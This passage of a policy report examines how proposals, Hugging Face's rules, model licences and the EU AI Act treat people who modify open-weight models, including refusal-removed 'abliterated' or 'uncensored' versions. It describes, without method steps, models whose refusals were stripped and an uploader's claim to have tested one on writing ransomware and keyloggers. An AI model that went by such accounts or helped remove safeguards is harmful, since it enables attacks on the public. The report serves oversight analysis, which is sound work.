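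Developers rarely report what happens when someone deliberately fine-tunes their model to be dangerous. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) identifies OpenAI's gpt-oss as the only frontier open-weight model known to have undergone such tests before release, and notes that few tools exist for running them. These tests show the public what modified versions of a model might be capable of, but they can't replace results for a particular modified model.

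### The Concordia AI framework

The newest proposal, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), comes from Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety and governance organisation, and Z.AI, which develops the GLM models. It covers only open-weight models whose capabilities in risky areas are close to the best available, so most community fine-tunes of small models would fall outside it.

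Under another proposal, developers would consider all the modified versions that other people could produce, not just the model they are about to release. Full release would be acceptable only if the remaining risk is low even for versions with their safeguards removed. Developers would also re-test the affected parts of a model whenever they make a material change to its training data, training methods, architecture, use of tools or form of release. This list is more specific than the Safety Card's "significant modifications", but it omits quantization, and "material" still leaves room for argument.

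Tse and colleagues are much less specific about people who modify someone else's model. They write that these model adapters need internal governance suited to their role, because the original developer's controls don't transfer with the weights. They don't say what a model adapter should test or publish, and they treat who is responsible for a harmful modification as an open question.

### What each proposal asks of modifiers

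| Proposal | Mainly addresses | What it asks of outside modifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Card (Chae and colleagues) | Anyone who publishes an open-weight model | New evaluations and an updated or new card |
| Deployment guidance (Partnership on AI) | Developers, modifiers, hosts and application makers | Tests for the intended use, and a supporting role in evaluation and documentation |
| Tests with and without safeguards (Bowen and colleagues) | Frontier companies | Nothing |
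| EvalCards (Dhar and colleagues) | Developers releasing their own models | Arguably an updated card after significant fine-tuning |
| Proportional evaluation (Paskov and colleagues) | Apparently original developers | Nothing in the summary |
| Risk framework (Tse and colleagues) | Developers of frontier open-weight models | Internal governance, but no particular report |

Only the Safety Card explicitly calls for modifiers to publish new results. These matter because, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), modified versions of a model can fail a safety evaluation that the original passed, and nothing ensures that anyone evaluates those versions before people use them. The paper adds that the gap between the tested model and the models in use grows with each generation of modifications. This is plausible on average but not inevitable, since some fine-tunes in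 the Canadian study gave fewer harmful answers than their originals.

None of these proposals is binding. Even the Safety Card's "must update or replace" instruction appears in a section that Chae and colleagues only "strongly recommend". Their revised Apache licence would give part of the notice legal force by requiring anyone who distributes a changed model to state in its card that they changed it, but it would not require them to test the result.

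## What Hugging Face and model licences require

Most people who publish a modified model are already bound by the terms of the site that hosts it and the licence of the original model. Unlike the proposed standards, these rules can have consequences. Hugging Face can take a model down, and some licences let the original developer withdraw permission to use the original model. But neither Hugging Face nor any of the main licences requires modifiers to benchmark a model's capabilities or measure its behaviour.

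### What an uploader has to supply

Hugging Face's guide for uploaders, *Model Cards*, says a card "should describe" the model, its intended uses and limitations, its training, its datasets and its evaluation results. The guide mostly explains what uploaders "can" specify in the structured data at the top of the card.

| Information | What Hugging Face asks for | If the uploader leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
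| Model card | It should cover uses, limits, training and results | The page has no description |
| Original model | Uploaders can name it | The page has no link to the original |
| Type of modification | Uploaders can state it | The site infers it from the link to the original |
| Licence | Uploaders can pick one or link to their own | The page shows no licence |
| Evaluation results | Uploaders can add them | The page shows no scores |

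The guide doesn't describe a check that would block an upload if any of these were missing, and about a third of the models that Laufer and colleagues examined had no model card.

Suppose that someone quantizes Orrery-8B-Chat, the fictional model from the Safety Card example. They could fill in everything except the evaluation results and the description with three lines:

```
license: apache-2.0
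base_model: orrery/Orrery-8B-Chat
base_model_relation: quantized
```

They might not have to type all three lines, because many software tools add such data automatically when they upload a model. The lines let readers find the original model and its card, and researchers have used the same links to count modifications. But they contain no information about how well the copy works or how it behaves.

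Hugging Face recognises four types of modification: fine-tunes, adapters, merges and quantized models. None covers direct weight editing, so an abliterated model has to be listed under one of them, presumably as a fine-tune, even if nobody trained it. Tags such as "abliterated" are voluntary, so a count of refusal-removed models based on tags will miss those whose publishers didn't add one.

Hugging Face comes closer to asking for a before-and-after comparison in its advice on releasing models. It suggests, but does not require, that publishers who also upload quantized versions link them to the original and "document performance differences". Most publishers would probably read "performance" as capability, so they could follow the advice and still miss a change in refusals like the one in the 8-bit R1 1776.

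### Scores that outsiders can add

Hugging Face's February 2026 post *Community Evals* introduced a shared system for test scores. Once a set of test questions has been published as a dataset and Hugging Face has approved it as a benchmark, a model's publisher can add a small file to the model's repository. The file must give the benchmark, the task and the score. The score then appears on the model's page and on the benchmark's leaderboard.

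Anyone can also submit a result for any model through a pull request (a proposed change to someone else's files), according to Hugging Face's *Evaluation Results*, which describes the feature as a work in progress. The site displays the result as "community-provided" while the request is open.

This partly solves the problem that a model's users may never see an outsider's results. MMLU-Pro is one of the approved benchmarks, so Abliterlitics could now put its score for the OBLITERATUS model on that model's page without the publisher's agreement. The score might not stay there long. According to the documentation, it is guaranteed to appear only while the request is open, and a publisher who dislikes the score could presumably close the request.

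Hugging Face gives a result a "verified" badge if the tester ran the evaluation on its computing service using the open-source tool Inspect AI. This makes a score much harder to invent, but a verified score can still mislead. If OBLITERATUS had tested its ten candidate settings on Hugging Face's servers, the best score would have owed just as much to chance.

The badges also put outsiders at a disadvantage. An outsider's unverified score carries a "community" badge while its pull request is open, but the documentation lists no equivalent badge for an unverified score from the model's publisher, who has a stronger motive to exaggerate.

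The file lacks several details that a reader needs for a comparison. It has an optional entry for the benchmark's version but none for the model's, so a publisher could replace the weights and leave the old score in place, though a careful reader could compare the dates. It also has no entry for the number of questions or the margin of error. The scale can vary too. One example in the documentation gives a score as 20.90 and another as 0.412, apparently a percentage and a fraction.

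Hugging Face uses four benchmarks as examples: MMLU-Pro, GPQA, GSM8K and HLE (a set of very hard academic questions). All four test capability. A refusal test could be added, but someone would have to publish the prompts as a dataset and get Hugging Face's approval.

Hugging Face complained in February that the best models now score above 91% on MMLU and 94% on GSM8K, so these tests no longer separate them well. The tests can still show whether a modification has damaged a model, and a high starting score helps because scores near 100% vary less by chance. On GSM8K's 1,319 problems, a drop from 94% to 92% is about two standard errors, while a drop from 60% to 58% is about one.

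Hugging Face also has most of what it needs to produce the capability half of a paired report. For many modified models, it has a record of the original, and it stores scores for both in the same format. Where both have a score on the same benchmark, the site could display them side by side, with a warning if the test set-ups differ. This would require no extra work from modifiers, and readers would easily notice a missing score next to the original's.

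### The content policy

Hugging Face has binding rules about content. *Hugging Face Content Policy*, a page from ConductAtlas, a service that archives companies' terms, quotes the possible penalties. Hugging Face can suspend or terminate accounts, and it can remove, disable or "unrank" content. Unranking presumably makes content harder to find.

The policy bans models that generate malicious code, as well as content for breaking into computer systems. It also bans "intentionally deceptive" content, as quoted in 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. A made-up benchmark score could arguably count as deceptive, but the policy's examples are disinformation, phishing, scams and inauthentic behaviour. ConductAtlas quotes a ban on rewarding people for likes, which protects one of the site's own popularity measures, but the quoted rules contain no similar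 protection for benchmark results.

One clause comes close to requiring a behavioural test. Before uploading anything, users "must take appropriate steps to minimise the risk" that it could generate child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material. ConductAtlas labels this as a duty on Australian users. The size of that risk is hard to judge without testing the model, but the clause doesn't mention testing or require anyone to publish results. Someone who deliberately removes a model's refusals would seem unable to comply unless they add another safeguard or leave the refusals on those subjects intact.

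### One model removed, thousands left

Stokel-Walker reported in the newsletter Transformer on 11 November 2026 that Hugging Face had removed one model marketed for cyberattacks, while many other models modified to remove refusals remained. 何 (2026) summarises the report in *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現*. The model that Hugging Face took down in early October was a version of GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, and was labelled for offensive cyber operations. The same uploader's other models stayed up, including a version of GLM-5.3 that supposedly refuses only 7.5% of harmful requests.

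Hugging Face evidently doesn't treat removing refusals as a violation in itself. As far as these reports show, the deleted model's stated purpose set it apart. Nobody has published a comparison of the two GLM-5.3 versions, so they may have behaved very differently or almost identically.

If the label was the reason, the modifier lost the model for accurately stating its intent. A competitor with the same weights could avoid this by writing "for research" or nothing. Publishing test results carries a similar risk. 何 mentions another GLM-5.3 derivative whose uploader claims to have tested it successfully on writing ransomware and programs that record keystrokes. That claim is a rough capability measurement, but it is also close to an admission that the model breaks the content policy. Enforcement that relies on what uploaders write will lead some of them to disclose less. Hugging Face could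 reduce this effect by testing suspicious models itself or acting on outside tests, whatever the card says.

People disagree about whether Hugging Face should host models with refusals removed. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, the developer of Heretic, told Transformer that most of the demand for them comes from legitimate research. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert, accepts that they help professionals look for weaknesses, but thinks Hugging Face should discuss its hosting policy. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, considers the benefits too small to justify the risk, since nobody can recall a model after release. A paired report would help establish facts that all three positions depend on, such as whether a model that agrees to help with an attack can do so competently.

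Hugging Face leans towards openness. Clubic's *Hugging Face : les cyberattaques pourraient menacer les IA open source* reports that its head of policy, Irene Solaiman, describes the site as necessarily permissive towards contributors and worries that repeated attacks will force open platforms to restrict access. When Tech Against Terrorism called for models that fail its test to be kept out of search results and recommendations, Hugging Face similarly replied that some of the group's proposals could restrict open research. This is a reasonable objection to hiding or removing models, since a researcher studying refusals may need the ones that fail. It is much weaker against a reporting rule, because researchers could still download every model and would know more about each one.

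### Removal for harm and removal for missing tests

Hugging Face acts most clearly against malicious software. In May 2026, it disabled a repository that imitated an OpenAI privacy tool and stole passwords from people who ran it. The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026) reports about 244,000 downloads in 18 hours, although the attackers had probably inflated the number. The attackers had copied OpenAI's model card almost word for word, so it accurately described OpenAI's model but not the malicious software. Researchers linked six more repositories to the campaign. Five had names that suggested compressed models, and one of those was also labelled "uncensored".

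In late November, the company disabled thousands of pages that led people to password-stealing software disguised as game cheats, according to TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages*.

For other harmful content, Hugging Face relies at least partly on complaints. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reports that the company had not banned several prolific uploaders by the time of publication, and that its spokesperson asked people to report offending models. Hugging Face's *Moderation* lists four reasons to choose from when reporting a model: an ethical issue, a legal issue, "not working" and "other". A badly damaged model could count as not working, but a model with an inflated score would probably have to go under "other". Reporting a model also opens a public discussion on its page, so a complaint about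 a misleading card could help readers even if Hugging Face does nothing.

None of these removals was because of missing or false measurements. Compliance with the content policy doesn't depend on having a good model card, or any card at all. Removing models for a missing test would also be harsh, since it would eliminate many harmless models from volunteers who can't afford to run one. A label reading "no behavioural test supplied" would be more proportionate.

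Hugging Face already has models scanned for malicious code. eSafety's *Hugging Face*, a guide from Australia's online safety regulator, explains that a partner company runs the scans and that users can see the results before they download a model, so they don't have to trust the uploader. A similar test of behaviour would take far more computing, because it has to run the model on hundreds of prompts, so Hugging Face might begin with the most popular models.

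Nvidia announced in September 2026 that it was buying Hugging Face, but the content policy doesn't seem to have changed so far. ConductAtlas captured the text on 22 August, before the announcement, and had recorded no change by 21 October. The text is still dated 10 April 2025, so the model marketed for cyberattacks was removed under rules that predate the sale. Enforcement could still change even if the text doesn't, and seven weeks is a short time to judge a new owner.

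### What licences ask of a modifier

A licence sets the conditions for copying, changing and redistributing a model. Chae and colleagues surveyed the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face and found that 61.4% had permissive licences, which allow almost any use. Apache 2.0 accounted for 223 models and MIT for 63. Another 21.2% referred to an acceptable use policy, a list of things that users must not do with the model, and 15% had no explicit licence. The survey was not limited to modified models, so the shares for those may differ.

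Apache 2.0 has four conditions for anyone who redistributes a work. They have to include a copy of the licence, keep existing copyright notices and pass on the contents of any file named NOTICE. They also have to make sure that changed files carry "prominent notices stating that You changed the files". A modifier could satisfy this last condition with one sentence:

> Sam Okafor changed these files.

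The sentence doesn't have to explain how or why Okafor changed them, or how the changes affected the model. MIT, the second most common licence in the survey, doesn't require such a sentence, only that people keep the original notice.

It isn't clear how the Apache condition applies to quantized copies, because its drafters had software in mind. It is more natural to call a quantized model "changed", since rounding alters nearly every weight, but someone could argue that it is just the "object" form of the original, with no changes to declare. The licence defines that form to include anything that results from "mechanical transformation" of the "source" form, such as a program translated into machine code.

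Meta and Google have written their own terms. The Llama 4 terms include a use policy, and Meta can end the licence of a user who violates it. Google can restrict the use of Gemma models covered by its terms. Chae and colleagues compared the two companies' use policies and found that both ban illegal uses, harmful uses and deception. Meta also requires the names of models built from Llama to begin with "Llama", and distributors must display "Built with Llama". Google's Gemma terms, like the Apache licence, require modified files to carry a notice of the change.

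None of these licences requires a benchmark. Meta's use policy comes closest to a duty to report, because it forbids failing to tell end users about the "known dangers" of an AI system. That could cover a modifier who discovers that a fine-tuned model encourages self-harm and says nothing. But it only applies to dangers the modifier knows about, so someone who runs no tests has nothing to disclose. A requirement to list what had not been tested wouldn't reward modifiers for skipping tests in this way.

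A model can also fall under several sets of terms. According to Chae and colleagues, the smaller models that DeepSeek made from other companies' models are subject to both the MIT licence and the original model's terms. Perplexity's smaller R1 1776 was made from one of these DeepSeek models, which was itself made from Llama. Someone who quantizes this R1 1776 model would have to check three companies' terms, none of which require reporting whether the censorship has come back.

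### Moving the change notice into the model card

Chae and colleagues rewrote Apache 2.0 for models. Their version moves the notice of changes from the changed files to the model card, where it must be prominent. This makes sense because people read model cards, but hardly anyone opens a weights file to look for a notice. It would also make the card a legal requirement for derivatives, which Hugging Face's own rules don't do.

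The revision also drops the distinction between source and object forms. Any modification counts as a derivative, whereas the current licence requires "an original work of authorship". The draft gives fine-tuning, adaptation and merging as examples. The list is open-ended, so quantization and direct editing should count too, although it doesn't mention them.

Another new condition resembles Meta's naming rule. If someone uses a model or its output to create or improve another model and then distributes the result, the new model's name must begin with the original model's name. This would make some ancestry visible, including the influence of models that only supplied training text, but the names would quickly become unwieldy. The name of a merge of three models would have to begin with all three names, and a fifth-generation descendant might need a name as long as a sentence.

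The draft also attaches a use policy. Chae and colleagues take its wording from Meta's Llama 4 text, so it would include the duty to disclose known dangers. A licensor could end the licence immediately after a serious breach. However, the draft defines "License" as the terms in Sections 1 to 9, and the use policy is in the new Section 10. This is probably an oversight, but a modifier could argue that the policy is not part of the licence.

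Sam Okafor's sentence would still satisfy the new notice requirement if it appeared prominently in the model card. A small addition could make the notice much more useful. The Artistic License, an older open-source licence, requires people to state how and when they changed each file. If the revised Apache licence required the same for models, modifiers would have to name the type of modification in the notice. The licence could also require them to state their intent and list what they didn't test, neither of which takes any computing time.

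A requirement to run a particular benchmark would fit less well in a licence. The benchmark might be obsolete within two years, while Apache's permission is perpetual, and some people who modify models couldn't afford to run it. A licence could avoid both problems by requiring people to publish results for the original and modified models on whatever tests they ran, and to say so if they ran none.

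A new licence would also not apply to models already released. Apache's copyright permission is irrevocable, so anyone who has one of the 223 models under the current licence can keep modifying it under those terms.

### Whether anyone could enforce the terms

Courts have enforced conditions like these for software. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer*, a 2008 case about model-railway software under the Artistic License, a US appeals court held that ignoring the licence's conditions, including a duty to describe changes, could be copyright infringement. The user didn't need to have signed anything, because only the licence gave it the right to copy the software, and that right depended on meeting the conditions.

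That reasoning depends on copyright, which it is doubtful that model weights have. Chae and colleagues note that copyright requires human authorship, whereas an automated training process produces the weights. There is no settled precedent, but they consider it more likely that weights aren't protected. If so, people might not need permission to copy them, and someone who leaves out the change notice has infringed nothing. The revised licence covers "intellectual property or other rights" to get around this, but a licence can't create a right that the licensor doesn't have. A model card may be better protected than the model, because a person usually wrote at least part of it.

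Without copyright, the original developer would have to rely on a contract, which requires consent. Chae and colleagues explain that US courts have generally been sceptical of terms that a website merely links to. In *Nguyen v. Barnes & Noble* (2014), an appeals court refused to bind a customer to terms behind a link at the bottom of the bookseller's pages. Many use policies are even less visible. Alibaba publishes one for its Qwen models but doesn't refer to it in the models' cards or licences. Since most models on Hugging Face can be downloaded without an account, many modifiers never click on anything that could count as agreement.

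An original developer also can't impose extra conditions just by writing them into a model card. Suppose the developer of Orrery-8B-Chat releases it under Apache 2.0 and adds, "Anyone who modifies this model must publish its refusal rate." Chae and colleagues argue that Apache's broad permission and its complete list of conditions leave no room for added limits on use, and the same argument seems to apply to added duties. The developer's sentence would be a request, and they would need a different licence to make it binding.

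A developer will rarely learn that someone is using a private copy of its model for a purpose the licence forbids. A missing change notice is much easier to spot because the model's page is public, and software could check pages across the whole site. But the developer first has to know that the model is a derivative, and a modifier who hides its origin won't have linked to the original. Comparing the weights can reveal the relationship. Even after finding a missing notice, few companies would go to court over it, since it would be difficult to show that the omission caused them any loss.

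Hugging Face is better placed than the licensors to require a statement about testing. People need an account to publish there, and Hugging Face's *Terms of Service* make the site's policies part of its agreement with them. It could therefore require the statement from everyone who uploads a modified model, without having to settle who owns the weights. It also wouldn't need a court to enforce this, because it could check for the statement at upload.

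## What the law requires of people who modify a model

A law can bind people who never agreed to a licence or a website's terms. The European Union's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model. The provider is whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under their own name. This includes people outside the EU and people who release models for free. Some of the duties concern test results, so the Act could in principle require someone who modifies a model to report them. But it doesn't specify when a modifier counts as the provider of a new model.

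The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) fill that gap. They explain how the Commission, the EU executive body that enforces this part of the Act, will interpret it. Under their test, almost nobody who modifies a model becomes a provider.

Even small language models can fall within the Act. The Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if it can generate language and its training took more than 10²³ operations (single calculations, such as multiplying two numbers). One of the Commission's examples has only 600 million parameters, about as many as the Qwen3 model that RACER IS OP edited, but exceeds this threshold because its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens.

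Volunteers may also be exempt because the Act covers models supplied "in the course of a commercial activity", even if they are free. The Commission lists uploading a model to a public repository as an example of putting it on the market, but doesn't explain when a hobbyist's upload is commercial. It says the provider is the developer who uploads the model, not the site that hosts it.

### The duties of a provider

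Article 53 of the Act gives providers four main duties:

1. Keep technical documentation, including the results of the model's evaluation, and show it to regulators on request.
2. Give documentation to companies that want to build the model into their own products.
3. Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law.
4. Publish a summary of the content used for training.

Only the fourth produces a public document. The evaluation results go to regulators who ask for them, so a person choosing between two models on Hugging Face might never see them.

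Recital 109 of the Act limits these duties for modifiers to the modification itself, for example by adding "information on the modifications, including new training data sources" to the existing documentation. According to the guidelines, the copyright policy and the training summary also need to cover only the new data. It would be hard to evaluate a modification without comparing the model before and after, so the first duty could be read as requiring a paired report. Neither the recital nor the guidelines state this explicitly.

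Most open releases would be exempt from that duty anyway. Article 53(2) removes the first two duties for models under a free and open-source licence if the weights, architecture and usage information are public. A modifier who counts as a provider and publishes under such a licence would still need a copyright policy and a training summary, but wouldn't have to give evaluation results to anyone.

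The exemption has a condition that resembles a model card requirement. The Commission writes that the public information on usage must cover at least the model's inputs and outputs, capabilities and limitations. This is the closest the Act comes to requiring modifiers to tell the public what a model can and can't do. But a few general sentences would probably be enough, and the guidelines don't require any testing to support them.

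A provider can lose the exemption by charging for access or limiting the licence to non-commercial use. Collecting personal data from people who download the model counts as charging, unless the data are used only to keep the model secure. A publisher who asks for an email address to build a mailing list might therefore have to keep evaluation results for regulators. A provider can restrict dangerous uses without necessarily losing the exemption, as long as the restrictions are proportionate to the risk.

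This exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Their providers have to evaluate the model, including with adversarial tests, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft.

### When a modifier becomes a provider

The Commission considers someone who modifies a model to be a provider only if the change significantly alters how general or capable the model is, or how much systemic risk it poses. As an indicator, the Commission uses a test that is much easier to check: whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original.

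If the modifier doesn't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it, the threshold is fixed at a third of 10²⁵ operations (about 3.3 × 10²⁴) for original models with systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ (about 3.3 × 10²²) for others.

The guidelines use a relative threshold because training a larger model on the same data takes more operations. A fixed threshold would therefore treat people who modify large models more strictly than people who make the same change to small ones. The Commission admits that few modifications may currently meet the test, which it describes as "primarily forward-looking". Its *General FAQ* goes further and says that people who modify a model become providers only in "exceptional circumstances".

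### The compute of an ordinary fine-tune

For most language models that use all their parameters for every token, the guidelines give a simple approximation:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more, which gives the factor of six.

Suppose someone fine-tunes a 27-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens, the equivalent of several hundred long novels. The original developer trained the model on 15 trillion tokens.

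| | Calculation | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 6 × 27 billion × 100 million | 1.6 × 10¹⁹ |
| Original training | 6 × 27 billion × 15 trillion | 2.4 × 10²⁴ |
| Threshold | One third of the original training | 8.1 × 10²³ |

The threshold is 50,000 times the compute used for the fine-tuning. In one of its examples, the Commission assumes that an Nvidia H100 processor peaks at 989 trillion operations a second and runs at half that speed in practice. At that rate, the fine-tuning would take one processor about nine hours and cost around $18 at $2 an hour. Reaching the threshold would take the same processor 52 years.

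The size of the model is the same on both sides, so it cancels out. Anyone who trains all the weights can compare tokens alone, and in this case would need more than 5 trillion. The next table applies this to some modifications discussed earlier. The lengths of the training examples are guesses, and each original is again assumed to have been trained on 15 trillion tokens.

| Modification | New training tokens | Distance below the threshold |
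|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's MAI-DS-R1: 460,000 examples of 5,000 tokens | 2.3 billion | About 2,200 times |
| The insecure-code model: 6,000 answers of 500 tokens | 3 million | About 1.7 million times |
| A quantized copy, or a model with directly edited weights | Few or none | Little or nothing to count |

The guesses would have to be wrong by a factor of thousands to change the result. Yet these modifications ended censorship, made models give malicious answers to unrelated questions, and cut refusal rates from nearly 100% to below 40%. Compute measures the work that went into a change, and very little work can remove a behaviour from a model.

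Oddly, the fixed values mean that a modifier can acquire duties because the original developer didn't disclose how much data it used. If the developer of the 27-billion-parameter model never disclosed this figure, and the modifier can't work it out, the threshold falls from 8.1 × 10²³ to 3.3 × 10²², which is about 24 times lower and equivalent to roughly 200 billion tokens. Even this lower threshold is 2,000 times the compute of the fine-tune in the example.

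The rules are less clear for merged models. When the Commission checks whether a model has passed 10²⁵ operations, it includes the compute that went into all the weights combined in it. A 70-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens takes 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the threshold, but merging two such models that were trained separately would bring the total to 1.26 × 10²⁵. Someone who averaged the two models' weights at home could then have made a model that the Act presumes to have systemic risk. Most merges probably combine fine-tunes of the same original, and it would make sense to count the shared training only once. The guidelines don't say whether to do this, or whether the second model's training counts as compute used for the modification.

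### Whether the number is the whole test

The one-third threshold is only indicative, and the guidelines call for a case-by-case assessment. Stripping the refusals from a model with systemic risk takes almost no compute, but it arguably changes that risk significantly. Because the Commission's principle is about significant changes in risk, a strict reading could make the person who did this a provider.

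I doubt that many modifiers who use a third or less of the original model's compute need to worry about being treated as providers. The Commission says that a model can meet its compute criterion without being general-purpose, or be general-purpose without meeting it, but it doesn't say that similar exceptions apply to modifications. Its FAQ says that modifiers become providers "specifically when" they use more than a third of the original's compute. However, the guidelines don't bind the courts, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the law authoritatively.

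The guidelines also seem to make the original developer responsible for foreseeing the risk from smaller modifications. One reason the Commission gives for the threshold is that the developer of a model with systemic risk can't reasonably foresee how a larger modification would change the risk. Developers can expect people to remove refusals, since Tech Against Terrorism found stripped versions of popular models online within three days of the originals, but side effects such as the malicious answers from the insecure-code model are harder to foresee. If the original has no systemic risk, as the Act would presume for the 27-billion-parameter model, these rules don't require anyone to assess the risk.

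### The Commission's powers

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information from providers, evaluate their models, request changes or a recall, and impose fines. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a provider with no turnover could in theory be fined €15 million. Companies that build a general-purpose model into their own products can also complain about its provider.

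All of these powers are for enforcing providers' duties. A modifier below the threshold has no such duties, however badly the modified model behaves. Recalling an open-weight model would also have little effect, because people keep the copies they have downloaded.

Models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. R1 1776 and MAI-DS-R1 were both released before the cut-off. Microsoft added a training summary to the MAI-DS-R1 model card in December 2025, although the Act probably didn't require one for this modification, based on the estimate above.

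### Judging a modification by its effects

*A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025) proposes a different approach, which is to measure how far a modified model's behaviour has moved from the original's. The Commission's science service, the Joint Research Centre, published the study, but outside experts wrote it, and it carries a notice that it doesn't represent the Commission's position. The experts set no threshold for when a model becomes new, which they regard as a policy decision.

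Their preferred method compares the capability profiles of the original and modified models. A tester uses tasks of graded difficulty to estimate each model's level in four cognitive domains, then adds up the differences to get a distance. If the original has levels of 4, 3, 5 and 4, and the modified model has 4, 3, 4 and 3.5, the distance is 0 + 0 + 1 + 0.5, or 1.5.

Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer this sum to the largest single difference because it adds up over successive changes in the same direction, which is useful for models with several generations of descendants. Suppose three people modify a model in turn, and each lowers one capability by 0.5 points. Each version differs from its parent by 0.5, but the last differs from the original by 1.5. With a threshold of 1, the last version counts as new compared with the original but not with its parent, so a regulator would have to specify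 the baseline. The one-third rule has a similar weakness, because several modifiers in a row could each stay below it.

### How CAPA compares two models' answers

The study's other direct method looks at individual answers, so it can detect the answer flips that an unchanged total hides. It uses a measure called CAPA, short for Chance Adjusted Probability Agreement, which Goel and colleagues introduced in 2025:

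CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the chance that the two models would choose the same option if each picked at random according to its own probabilities. For each multiple-choice question, the tester multiplies the two models' probabilities for every option and adds up the products, then averages over all the questions. Expected agreement is what two unrelated models with the same accuracy would reach. With four options, and with a and b as the average probabilities that the two models give to the right answer, it is

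ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)/3

A simpler version of CAPA treats each model's chosen answer as certain. Suppose the original and a quantized copy each get 800 of 1,000 four-option questions right, including 750 of the same ones. They both miss the same 150 questions, and choose the same wrong option on 120 of those. They therefore give the same answer to 870 questions, an observed agreement of 0.87. The expected agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2/3, or 0.653. CAPA is 0.217/0.347, or about 0.63, although an accuracy table would show no change. Two models that always gave the same answer would score 1, and unrelated models would score about 0.

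The full version of CAPA, which uses probabilities, can make an exact copy look like an unrelated model. If a model gives the right option a probability of 80% on every question and divides the rest equally among the other three, its observed agreement with itself is 0.8² + 3 × 0.067², or 0.653. This equals the expected agreement, so CAPA is 0, as it would be for an unrelated model. Real models are nearly certain about many questions, so they would score higher against themselves. But Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest treating a model as new whenever CAPA falls below a fixed threshold, so an uncertain model could count as new without being modified. A regulator could avoid this by using the simpler version, or by first measuring how the original scores against itself.

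The two direct methods can give different results. A copy with many flips can have the same capability profile as the original. A model that answers easy questions identically but does much better on the hardest ones can have a high CAPA but a different profile. Pacchiardi and colleagues favour profiles because the Act defines general-purpose models by their range of abilities, and because CAPA depends heavily on the choice of benchmark.

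### Refusals in a capability profile

The preferred method would not detect the most important change in models whose refusals have been removed. Model A in the earlier invented example stopped refusing most harmful requests, but its arithmetic barely changed. If its other abilities were just as stable, its capability profile would identify it as the same model, while the broken model B would probably count as new.

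CAPA on a knowledge test has the same limitation. Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge that a system's capabilities may stay the same while "its propensities (and hence risk) may have changed". They suggest adding a profile of propensities, meaning how a model tends to act, but leave this for future work. For now, the proposal to judge models by behaviour mostly measures their capabilities.

### Cheaper stand-ins for testing

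Testing every modified model is expensive, so the study also considers proxy measures, which describe the modification instead of its result. These include the modification's cost, the compute used, the amount and variety of data, and the modification's strength, measured for example by how many parameters changed. The Commission's one-third rule is one such proxy.

All of the proxies can describe a fine-tune, but for quantization the study rules out cost, compute and data, leaving only the strength of the quantization, such as the number of bits. On this view, the Commission's test can't measure the change in a quantized model, which is probably the most common kind of modified model after fine-tunes and adapters. The study's list doesn't include direct weight editing, but it isn't meant to be complete.

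Pacchiardi and colleagues stress that adding skills to a model is much harder than removing them. The same amount of compute can therefore produce a small improvement or a large loss, and a single threshold can't be right for both. They propose experiments to find out which proxies work. A researcher would apply one kind of modification at several strengths to several models, measure how each model's profile changes, and check whether the strength predicts the change. They give the example of quantizing three older language models to 8, 6 and 4 bits. A regulator would set a threshold for the proxy only after such experiments.

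The number of bits may be a poor predictor of refusals, since Kaya's 4-bit copies were more compliant than the original for one model and less compliant for another.

Compute has a practical advantage over a behavioural test because a modifier can estimate it before starting, usually within minutes. If the law used behaviour to decide who has duties, every modifier would have to test both the original and the modified model to find out whether they had any. Pacchiardi and colleagues call this "moderately burdensome", which is probably too mild for someone who uploads dozens of quantized copies. However, the tests would also produce most of a paired report.

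The Commission writes that its approach may change as the technology and the market evolve, and that it might use benchmarks in future to decide which models are general-purpose.

### California's threshold

Chae and colleagues write that California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires developers to disclose safety risks, but applies mainly to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. That threshold is ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

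The fine-tune in the example used about six million times less compute than the threshold. Adding the original model's training brings the total to 2.4 × 10²⁴, which is still 40 times too low. A model trained on 15 trillion tokens would need about 1.1 trillion parameters to reach the threshold, if it used all of them for every token. A volunteer modifying a model of ordinary size is therefore far below the threshold, whether or not the original training is counted.

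### Congress and refusal-removed models

In April, researchers demonstrated these models to members of Congress and staff behind closed doors, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *House Lawmakers Get a Chilling Demo of ‘Jailbroken’ AI* (2026). The researchers were from NCITE, a counterterrorism research centre at the University of Nebraska at Omaha that the Department of Homeland Security supports. NCITE held another demonstration on Capitol Hill shortly before the anniversary of the September 11 attacks (NCITE, 2026).

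The committee says extremists are increasingly turning to uncensored models. This is a stronger claim than Tech Against Terrorism's in October, which reported no evidence of terrorists using the models it tested, apart from one extremist chatbot. WXXI News mentions one person in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives. A few such cases are consistent with both accounts but don't establish a trend.

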